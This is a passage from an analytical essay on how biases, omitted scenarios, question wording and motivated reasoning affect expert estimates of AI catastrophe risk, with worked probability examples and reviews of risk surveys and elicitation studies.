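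The omission can also change which safeguard looks best. Suppose one safeguard halves the first probability and another halves the second and third. In the full model, the second safeguard is better, lowering the total risk to 0.85%, compared with 0.95% for the first. In the model with one pathway, the first safeguard halves the risk and the second appears to have no effect.

Leaving out a pathway doesn't always lower the estimate. If the second and third pathways occur only in years when the first does, the total is 0.5% with or without them. An omission can even raise the estimate, for example if an analyst estimating an AI system's net effect on cyberattacks leaves out the ways it helps defenders.

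### Missing branches

Analysts can forget a pathway even when they don't want a low answer, and the people they consult may not notice. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams that sorted the possible causes of a car failing to start into branches, such as the ignition system, the fuel system and "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Others saw a tree with several branches missing.

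If some branches of a fault tree normally account for 40 of 100 failures and "all other problems" for 10, people shown the tree without those branches should put 50 under "all other problems". But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing. An analyst therefore can't rely on a catch-all category to make up for an incomplete list, or treat an expert's approval of the list as good evidence that it is complete.

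Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability (people may not think of causes they can't see), ambiguity (they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to) and credibility (they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important). All three can apply to people who have no stake in why cars fail to start.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. An analyst who asks separately about fraudulent emails and fraudulent phone calls may therefore get a higher total than one who asks about both together.

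### One risk, several reported figures

An analyst also has to define the harm, choose a time period, and decide whether to subtract the risk that would exist anyway. In the example with three pathways, suppose half of the events would kill more than 50 people and three-quarters of every risk would exist without AI.

| What the analyst reports | Probability |
|---|---|
| Any event within ten years | 11.3% |
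| Any event within one year | 1.2% |
| An event within one year that kills more than 50 people | 0.6% |
| The increase due to AI in the chance of any event within one year | 0.3% |
| The increase due to AI in the chance of an event through the first pathway that kills more than 50 people within one year | 0.06% |

The highest figure is about 180 times the lowest, although the experts' beliefs are the same in every row. Each figure is the correct answer to a different question, but someone who sees it described only as "the risk" can't tell which question.

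A narrower definition of harm usually lowers the estimated probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, a Californian law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Counting only the deaths would give a lower estimate, unless every event that caused that much damage also killed that many people. But a narrower definition may hardly change the expected damage if a few very large events cause most of it.

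A longer period can't lower the probability that the harm happens at least once, but it can lower the average risk per year if most of the danger comes soon after a system's release. The ten-year figure in the table is based on a constant yearly risk, so it would be too low if the risk were growing.

Subtracting a baseline lowers the estimate unless the harm could not happen without AI, as when an AI system escapes human control. A developer can also use its previous system as the baseline. If ten successive systems each add 0.1 percentage points of risk, no single release looks important, but together they add a full percentage point. Jackson and colleagues report that as attackers adopt AI, data on attacks without it will become harder to get, so researchers may have to measure the baseline by running experiments with recruited participants.

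Assuming that safeguards work lowers the estimate too, unless the pathway bypasses them. Suppose an attack must get past three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1% of attacks. If a single stolen password also disables all three in 2% of attacks, that rises to about 2.1%. Many AI risk models also assume that attackers and defenders don't adapt to each other. This can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on which side would adapt faster.

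### Does splitting an argument lower its probability?

People disagree about whether splitting an argument into many steps, as Carlsmith did, understates the probability of its conclusion. In principle it shouldn't, because correct conditional probabilities give the same product however many steps there are. Critics argue that people often misjudge the conditional probabilities and may also be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. They call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy.

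The effect of this reluctance depends on how likely the event is. Suppose an expert moves every probability a fifth of the way toward 50%. The table shows the estimates she would give for a likely event and a rare one if the analyst split each into equally probable steps.

| Number of steps | Estimate when the true probability is 74% | Estimate when the true probability is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 10.8% |
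| 2 | 62% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 21% | 0.5% |

Adding steps lowers both estimates. For the likely event, this increases the error. For the rare event, a direct question gives an estimate nearly eleven times too high, six steps bring it close to the true value, and twelve reduce it to half the true value. The critics' objection is therefore strongest when a conclusion is likely and the analyst has divided it into many nearly certain steps.

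A chain can also understate a risk because it describes only one route. Suppose one step requires an attacker to write his own malware, which has a probability of 40%, but half of the attackers who can't write it could buy it. The analyst should have asked whether the attacker gets working malware by any means, which has a probability of 70%. Asking the narrower question lowers the final risk estimate by 43%.

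Defenders of chains point out that separate steps guard against the conjunction fallacy and show reviewers exactly where they disagree.

An analyst can check for the problem by also asking the expert for the steps that lead to the opposite outcome. Suppose the probabilities of her six steps to a catastrophe multiply to 5%. She then lists six steps to a safe outcome and gives each a probability of 85%, which multiplies to 38%. One of the two outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 43%. At least one of the two estimates is too low, and the expert has to find out which.

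### Assumed independence

Assuming that events are independent can raise or lower a risk estimate. Suppose an attacker's AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system succeeds at each of two steps 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, so the average success rate for each step is 50%.

| | If the analyst assumes independence | If he allows for the system's strength |
|---|---|---|
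| Both steps succeed | 25% | 41% |
| At least one step succeeds | 75% | 59% |

Assuming independence makes the risk look too low if the attack needs both steps, and too high if either step is enough. In the example with three pathways, the overestimate is limited because the total must lie between 0.5% and 1.2% however the pathways are related. The underestimate can be much larger. Two steps with a probability of 1% each have a joint probability of 0.01% if they are independent, but 1% if they always occur together.

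Jackson and colleagues think AI systems' capabilities probably rise together, since a system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at avoiding detection too. Yet most current models assume independence, and Touzet and colleagues likewise find that published estimates tend to overlook such dependencies. A practical reason is that the number of pairs that could be related grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten. The analyst may have to guess how strongly each pair is related, which could add more uncertainty than it removes.

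### Analysts' leanings and the models they choose

An analyst's preferences can affect the answer through any of these choices. Some evidence on whether preferences do influence such choices comes from an experiment in which 71 teams (158 researchers in total) analysed the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and their results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

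Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared the results with the researchers' views. The average estimated effect of immigration on support was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. These differences are small, but the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau controlled for academic discipline, experience, statistical skill and team size. A gap of 0.085 is like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

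They attribute 68% of this gap to combinations of five decisions. For example, a team could measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by the number of recent arrivals, and could include all the available countries or only some. Only teams that opposed immigration used the combinations with the most negative average results, and only teams that favoured it used those with the most positive. The 68% may be too high, because the average for a combination that only one team used is just that team's result.

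The researchers who ran the experiment, including Breznau, had earlier concluded that the teams' characteristics did not explain their results. Their preferred analysis compared teams while holding the choice of methods constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the influence of a team's views, because those views can affect the result by leading the team to choose a particular method.

Other participants rated the teams' methods without knowing the results, and on average scored both the pro- and anti-immigration teams lower than the moderate ones. But only nine teams opposed immigration, and researchers' views weren't randomly assigned. Borjas and Breznau also don't know which models the teams tried and discarded, or whether the teams deliberately favored results they liked, since a researcher might just have stopped looking once a result made sense to her.

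Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but attributed the effect to a coding error that in practice excluded 80 results from four teams. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains that the link with ideology appears only when the analysis controls for discipline by comparing teams within the same category of disciplines. Each of the four teams was alone in its category, so it had no comparison team and did not affect the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

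Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They had found a significant effect in 88.2% of 883 models, using a lenient 10% threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl found a positive and significant effect in only three of 84 models. Both pairs used data from the same experiment, so whether ideology appears to affect the choice of models depends heavily on which models are used to test for the effect.

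The experiment is weak evidence that the teams' views influenced their results, because the unadjusted differences are so small and the larger gap depends on disputed controls. It is much better evidence that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data.

### Scenario coverage in AI risk models

Unlike the immigration teams, analysts of AI risk can often choose their question and their data, and they also have to decide which scenarios to include. Jackson and colleagues think many current estimates may be lower bounds because there are too many possible scenarios to model them all. Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios tend to concentrate on one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the path from the source of the danger to the harm.

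Analysts have no objective test for whether they have included enough scenarios. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where researchers have established lists of attack methods. Analysts listing scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems have no historical cases to check their lists against.

A partial model gives a lower bound only if its estimates are not too high. If cautious experts put the first of the three pathways at 2% instead of 0.5%, a model of that pathway alone overstates the true total of 1.2%. An analyst who knows that the scenarios are incomplete and the inputs are cautious can't tell whether the result is too low or too high.

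Adding detail to one scenario doesn't make up for leaving others out. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can look more accurate than they are. Comparing models with different structures can show which assumptions matter most, but if their designers all started from the same list of scenarios, the models will share its omissions. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that starts by classifying AI systems' capabilities, knowledge and areas of impact instead of listing familiar scenarios. This may reveal overlooked pathways, although someone still has to choose the categories.

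Some workshop participants wanted AI developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to check them. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. A developer that wanted a low estimate could leave out a scenario for lack of data, use its previous system as the baseline, and assume that its safeguards work. A campaign group that wanted a high estimate could count a wide range of harms over thirty years, and either could give a respectable reason for each choice.

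These are opportunities for motivated choice, but the workshop produced no evidence that anyone has taken them. A scenario may be missing because the analyst never thought of it, had no data or had too little time, or because publishing it would help attackers. An omission would be more suspicious if a developer left a scenario out of its own assessment but included it when assessing a competitor's similar system.

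## Research designs that separate motive from prior belief

A developer that leaves a scenario out of its own risk assessment but includes it in a competitor's may want its own estimate to be low, or it may sincerely believe that its own system can't do what the scenario requires. Researchers call this problem observational equivalence because motivated reasoning and unmotivated reasoning from different prior beliefs predict the same data. Hutmacher and colleagues cite Druckman and McGrath's 2019 account of the problem and quote a 2025 review by Ditto and colleagues on the "deep entanglement between priors and desires". People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so they also tend to expect the evidence that pleases them.

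### Two readers with no preference

Suppose a study reports that an AI system is safe. The study has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. If a reader's initial probability that the system is safe is p, she should expect a reliable study to report safety with probability

x = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

An unreliable study would report safety half the time whatever the truth. After reading the report, she should put the chance that the study is reliable at

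x / (x + 0.5)

Someone who began 90% sure that the system was safe gets 0.82/1.32, or 62%, while someone who began 20% sure gets 0.26/0.76, or 34%. The table also shows what each person should have thought if the study had reported danger instead.

| Initial probability that the system is safe | Study probably reliable, if it reports safety | Study probably reliable, if it reports danger |
|---|---|---|
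| 90% | 62% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 34% | 60% |

Neither reader prefers a particular conclusion, yet each trusts the study more when it agrees with what she already believed. Even so, the study should move both readers' beliefs in the same direction. If it reports that the system is safe, the first reader's probability of safety should rise from 90% to 95%, and the second's from 20% to 37%.

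The second reader could easily use her initial belief twice. She might mark the study down to 34% because it surprised her, then work out how much such a doubtful study should change her belief, and reach only 30%. Someone with no stake could make the same arithmetic error, though an observer might mistake it for stubbornness.

### What changes along with the motive

Researchers have often looked for political bias by changing a study's conclusion or a policy's supporters. In an outcome-switching experiment, everyone reads about the same methods, but researchers randomly vary the conclusion they report. In a party-cue experiment, everyone reads the same information about a policy, but researchers randomly vary which party endorses the policy. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that these designs often violate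 excludability, the assumption that random assignment affects people's answers only through the motive under study.

Switching a study's conclusion from "safe" to "dangerous" makes it unwelcome to a shareholder, but also surprising if she already thought the system was safe. For a reader who was 90% confident beforehand that the system was safe, surprise alone lowers the study's rating from 62% to 26%. Randomisation guarantees that the switch caused the drop, but it doesn't show whether readers marked the study down because its conclusion was unwelcome or because it was surprising.

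A party's endorsement can also be informative, because someone who thinks her party usually supports good policies has a reason to think a policy it endorses is good. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. The first result makes sense if people use endorsements to fill gaps in their knowledge. It doesn't rule out a motive, because clear information also leaves less room to justify a preferred answer.

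Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, notes that most of the 51 experiments in Ditto's meta-analysis used one of these two designs. The similar bias that the meta-analysis found among liberals and conservatives could therefore partly reflect what each group already believed.

### Assigning a side and changing the order

Assigning a stake at random, as Mayraz did with his farmers and bakers, makes prior beliefs the same on average in both groups. But it may not fully isolate motive, because a stake or a role may direct people's attention as well as their wishes, especially if they have to argue for something.

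Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, added a test based on the order of information. A rational learner who remembers everything should reach the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. If she starts at even odds and sees one item that triples the odds and another that halves them, she ends at 1.5 to 1, or 60%, in either order. But if the first item gives her a reason to want a particular answer, it could change how she reads the second.

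In the first study, participants read about real American ballot propositions, with reasons for or against them and examples of politicians who supported or opposed them. Endorsements from a participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. Participants also found arguments that agreed with their prior views more persuasive. But whether they saw the endorsements before or after the reasons made no difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect.

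The second study removed the party information and assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the evidence were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if assigned to argue for it than against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who learned their side before reading. Participants also gave their opinions after each piece of information, and these answers suggest that about half of the extra effect arose while they were reading.

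Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics may be less common than people believe, and may arise mainly when people are arguing. The second study is strong evidence that having to argue changes how people process information, but weaker evidence about desire, because the order in which people learn things can matter for other reasons. In an older experiment they describe, people remembered vague sentences better if they were told beforehand that the sentences were about doing laundry. Knowing their side could likewise help people see which facts are relevant.

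The lack of an order effect in the first study does not rule out motivated reasoning. Someone who learns late that her party opposes a proposition could still go back over the reasons she remembers and discount those in favour. If she did this as thoroughly as someone who knew from the start, the order would make no difference even though both were motivated.

### Starting from even odds

The reader who began at 50% has no reason to change her opinion of the study, whichever result it reports. An experiment by the economist Michael Thaler, which Little and Nunnari describe, put every participant in this position. Participants first gave a median, the value they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message, which might be wrong, saying that the truth was above or below their median. Because they considered both answers equally likely, the message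 gave them no evidence about whether to trust it. They still tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

This is one of the clearest ways to separate a wish from a prior belief, but it depends on participants stating their medians accurately. Suppose a participant privately thinks there is a 60% chance that the truth is above the number she gave. With the reliability figures used earlier, she should rate the message 54% likely to be reliable if it says "above" and 46% if it says "below", an eight-point gap without any motive. The messages are also artificial, since a real safety report seldom tells an expert only that the truth lies above or below her best guess.

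### Judging the methods before the result

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, used more realistic evidence. In four experiments with 4,010 participants in total, some people rated the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its result, and others rated it afterwards. The first group's ratings could not depend on whether the result was welcome, so the researchers used them as a benchmark.

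They also measured desire and belief separately. In one experiment, which Celniker's dissertation describes in detail, the study concluded that capital punishment reduces murder rates. Participants had already said whether they supported capital punishment and whether they thought it was effective. Someone can support it as just retribution while doubting that it deters anyone.

People who knew a study's result rated its methods more in line with their existing views than people who did not know the result. Preferences and prior beliefs each independently affected the ratings. The bias lowered ratings of studies with unwelcome results more than it raised ratings of studies with welcome ones.

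Unmotivated readers would produce the same asymmetry if they took "quality" to mean the chance that a study is right. Before the result, both readers in the example rate the study at 50%. Afterwards, the one who began 90% sure of her belief raises her rating by 12 points if the result agrees with her and lowers it by 24 if it doesn't. Celniker reports that two critics, Baron and Jost, defended such lower ratings as rational for someone with good reason to be confident in her belief.

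Celniker replies that some features of a study don't depend on its result. A sample of 200 people is just as large when the result is unwelcome, and the murder rate measures violent crime equally well whether or not it fell. The experiments therefore asked participants about specific aspects of the methods. This is a good answer to the extent that participants judged each aspect separately, but someone who thinks the study is wrong after seeing the result might rate every aspect lower.

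The independent effect of preferences is also less secure than the effect of knowing the result, because a few survey questions measure belief imperfectly. Suppose ratings depend only on what people truly believe, desire has a correlation of 0.7 with that belief, and 30% of the variation in measured belief is random error. A standard regression would then estimate the influence of desire at about half that of measured belief, although desire has none. This happens because desire is correlated with the part of people's beliefs that the questions missed. Such measurement error does not undermine the comparison between people who did and did not know the result, because they were randomly assigned to those groups.

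### When belief and desire conflict

Researchers can also look for people who expect one answer and hope for another. A shareholder might think there is only a 20% chance that her company's system is safe. Based on her beliefs alone, she should give a reassuring study a 34% chance of being reliable and an alarming study a 60% chance. If she trusts the reassuring study more, her beliefs can't explain why.

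Wishful thinking also can't explain why people are pessimistic about their own chances of rare good events. But this pessimism shows only that some other influence was stronger. Wishful thinking may still have made people less pessimistic than they would have been otherwise.

A researcher can also be wrong about what someone wants. A person who expects bad news may prefer to brace for it, and someone who has predicted a disaster for years may partly want to be proved right. People whose beliefs conflict with their desires may also be unrepresentative. A shareholder who still thinks her company's system is dangerous has resisted the temptation to believe otherwise, so she may be less biased than her colleagues.

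### Paying for accuracy

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to set aside an answer they prefer, but doesn't change their prior beliefs. If two groups give estimates 20 percentage points apart, and payment reduces the gap to 12, the change suggests that at least some answers depended on what people stood to gain. Payment can reveal misreporting in political surveys, for instance, where people may give an answer that flatters their party even when they know it is wrong.

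The eight points that disappeared could also have come from carelessness, because payment can make people try harder, as in Engelmann and colleagues' dot experiment, and extra effort can correct unmotivated mistakes too. The 12 points that remain are just as ambiguous, because someone who has sincerely convinced herself of a number expects to earn the most by reporting it. Some people may also change their answers to what they think the researcher considers correct, without believing it.

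### Where the prior came from

A prior belief can itself result from earlier motivated reasoning, although most of these designs treat it as an explanation that doesn't involve motive. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people choose which sources to trust rather than absorbing information passively.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that a system is safe and reads four studies of the kind described above, two reassuring and two alarming. If she treats them alike, she ends at 50%. If she wants the system to be safe, and so gives the reassuring studies their usual weight but ignores the alarming ones, she ends at 84%. When a fifth study reports that the system is safe, she calculates that the study is 61% likely to be reliable. That calculation is correct given her 84% prior, but her wish for the system to be safe produced that prior.

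A researcher who compared her with an impartial reader who was also at 84% would find no difference and might conclude that motives played no part. Adjusting for prior beliefs can therefore remove part of the bias the researcher is looking for. Not adjusting can exaggerate the bias, because people also come to want things for good reasons, as when someone supports a policy because the evidence convinced them that it works. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment on numeracy, the adjustment made little difference. Celniker and Ditto measured desire and belief at the same time, so their study can't show which came first. To find out, researchers would have to follow people from before they had either.

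### Tests an analyst could use

A risk analyst usually can't assign experts to companies at random or give them shares, but can borrow parts of these designs. For example, the analyst can ask an expert in advance how far each possible result would move her estimate. An expert who is 90% sure that a system is safe, and accepts the reliability figures above, should say that a reassuring study would raise her estimate to 95% and an alarming one would lower it to 79%. If the study is alarming and she lowers her estimate only to 88%, she has to explain what changed.

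| Test | Result that suggests a motive | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Have the expert rate a study's methods before and after she sees the result | She objects to the sample size only after an unwelcome result | Surprise led her to read more carefully |
| Record in advance how far each result would move her | She moves less than she said after bad news, but as far as she said after good news | She noticed a real flaw in the alarming study |
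| Show her equivalent evidence about her own company's system and a competitor's | She applies a stricter standard to evidence against her own company's system | She knows relevant facts about her own company's system |
| Compare her confidential estimate with her published one | The published figure is closer to what her employer would like | She learned something between the two |
| Follow experts who gave the same estimate before some of them acquired a stake | Those with a stake move towards the answer that suits it | They took the job because their views were already changing, or learned more once there |
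| Compare her errors on questions where she does and doesn't have a stake | Her errors lean towards the welcome answer only where she has a stake | Those questions share a trend that she missed |

Comparing an expert's confidential and published estimates tests whether she misreports her belief. If the two agree, the belief itself may still be motivated. The other tests can detect a change in belief, but only the one that follows experts over time, starting before they have a stake, has much chance of detecting a motive that had already shaped an expert's initial estimate.

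The analyst can check some alternative explanations by giving the same test to a second expert who has the same initial estimate but no known stake. If the second expert also starts criticising the sample size after an alarming result, surprise is enough to explain the shareholder's response. If the second expert raises the objection before seeing the result, the flaw is probably real, and the analyst should ask why the shareholder didn't mention it earlier.

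## What surveys and elicitations of AI risk reveal about bias

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

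AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. A median can jump like this when many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead.

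### Different surveys, different disasters

Other surveys have asked about other outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question that AI Impacts had used.

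| Respondents | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050 | From low to 80%, and some gave no estimate |
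| Cybernews | A catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than 40% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| The 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, from each risk in 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

These estimates are of different risks. In the last row, a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, though by some estimates existing cybercrime costs more. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. That would include a disaster from which humanity recovers but not permanent disempowerment without mass deaths, while AI Impacts' question does the reverse.

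What an estimate refers to can also change when people repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described AI Impacts' median as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", leaving out disempowerment. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Its summary says "this decade", which would leave only about four years. Either change could be a slip or a simplification, so neither is good evidence of a motive.

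### Answers that depend on the wording

AI Impacts also asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When the question was instead about when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey do not know why the gap is so large, although they think the definitions and wording contribute.

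This gap matters for a chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's, which begins with whether people will be able to build powerful AI by 2070. An analyst who used this survey to estimate a similar first step would get a probability above 50% from one wording and below 50% from the other.

A fixed preference can't easily explain the gap, because someone who hopes that machines will do everything soon should lean toward early dates in both versions. The questions more likely bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest test results, while "every occupation" may suggest priests, judges and nurses. Even so, if a change of wording can move the answer by 56 years, the evidence constrains it only loosely, and people's wishes could shift it a lot too.

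Wording also affected the answers about catastrophe, but less. In the 2023 survey, according to IFLScience, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a probability above 10%, depending on the wording of the question. When asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, 38% gave at least a 10% probability to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. This question assumes that such machines will exist, so a terrible outcome should be more likely than in a question that allows for their never arriving. The 38% figure is therefore surprisingly low, unless some researchers don't consider every permanent loss of power extremely bad.

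The study of 24 risks raises a related problem, because splitting a danger into more categories can raise the total. If 18 risks each have a 10% probability and are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe within five years is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If one disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as 10%. Asking the same experts for this overall probability would show how much overlap they assumed, or whether they had thought about the total.

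Changes over time are harder to interpret than differences in wording. The year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to earlier editions, so new wording doesn't explain the 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts recruited respondents from six publication venues that year, up from two. The shift could reflect rapid progress in AI, a different mix of respondents, or both.

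### Nine cybersecurity experts

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used SaferAI's elicitation method to study ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten quantities for AI systems at five levels of ability, for a total of 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

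One expert's estimate for attackers using a capable AI system was a third of the baseline for attackers with little or no AI. A capable system should not normally make attackers worse off, so the expert seems to have overlooked the baseline. If Kunda is right that people believe what they want only when they can justify it, inattention is a better explanation than a wish to make AI look harmless, because such a low estimate would be very hard to defend in a discussion with the other experts.

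The mistake could still affect the result. Suppose the other eight experts think AI raises the quantity to 1.5 times its baseline and the ninth enters a third of the baseline. The average is about 1.37 times the baseline, so the estimated increase falls from 50% to 37%.

Another expert gave identical answers for all five levels of ability on one quantity. The expert may have anchored on the first answer or grown tired. But identical answers are correct if AI can't affect whatever limits the quantity, and workshop participants did discuss constraints on the number of attackers, which AI can't remove. The expert's written reasons are a better guide than the numbers to why the answers were identical.

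Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with a low correlation may be overconfident about unusual opinions, or may know something the others don't. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this method also can't detect an error that all nine experts share.

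Experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI systems became more capable. This could reflect real uncertainty. It could also be partly an effect of the scale, because estimates of quantities can spread more widely than probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

### What people could gain from each answer

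Most people who estimate AI risk could benefit from a low answer in some ways and a high one in others.

| Person | Possible gain from a low estimate | Possible gain from a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company | Fewer restrictions on its products, and more valuable shares | A reputation for building something powerful, or a bigger budget for safety research |
| Academic AI researcher | Prestige and public funding for the field | Grants for work on AI safety |
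| Member of a campaign group | A hearing from officials who distrust alarming claims | Donations, status and progress toward the group's mission |
| Owner of a large AI company | Customers' trust and light regulation | Rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow |

The table lists possible incentives and doesn't show that anyone has acted on them. TVW reports the last one as an argument that some sceptics make. To test for motive, an analyst has to say beforehand which way a person's stake should push their estimate. Otherwise any number an AI company's employee gives will look motivated, because a low one protects sales and a high one advertises the product.

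Some people who work at AI companies recognise that their jobs may bias their views of risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former AI company employees. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. Someone in his position has a motive to believe that the risk is serious and that his work reduces it, but he may also have taken the job because he already believed both.

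### Differences between groups

Kauk notes that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts on AI risk gave estimates roughly ten times as high as those of superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting other events. The experts may have known more about AI, had careers that depend on the danger being real, or chosen those careers because they were already worried. The superforecasters had a reputation for accuracy to protect, but they had earned it on questions that were settled sooner and concerned more ordinary events.

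Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at AI companies that AI could improve itself explosively. Wanting their work to seem safe might make company researchers more sceptical, but explosive growth would also make their work extremely important and their companies very valuable, which might make them less so. They may also have seen unpublished results, so we cannot infer the cause from the difference alone.

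In Svenska Dagbladet's survey, the three most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, all came from mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Three answers are too few to determine whether the professors influenced each other or were each persuaded separately by similar arguments.

Even a much larger survey could miss a real difference between employers because individual answers vary so much. Answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between company researchers and academics, a survey with the same variation would need about 330 people in each group. With 50 in each, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

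Funding can give the people who run a survey a stake in its results, as it can the people who answer it. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that most of the national security experts surveyed considered the risk of an AI catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. A sponsor could affect which questions a survey includes and which results are publicised without changing respondents' beliefs. The disclosed support is a reason to check the questions, but it is not evidence that they were slanted.

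### Who takes the job and who answers the survey

People's beliefs about AI risk also influence where they work. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a mission to avoid catastrophe and attracted many employees who share it. High estimates from their staff could therefore reflect who chose to work there. But some researchers have left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and their departures would lower the average estimate among those who remain.

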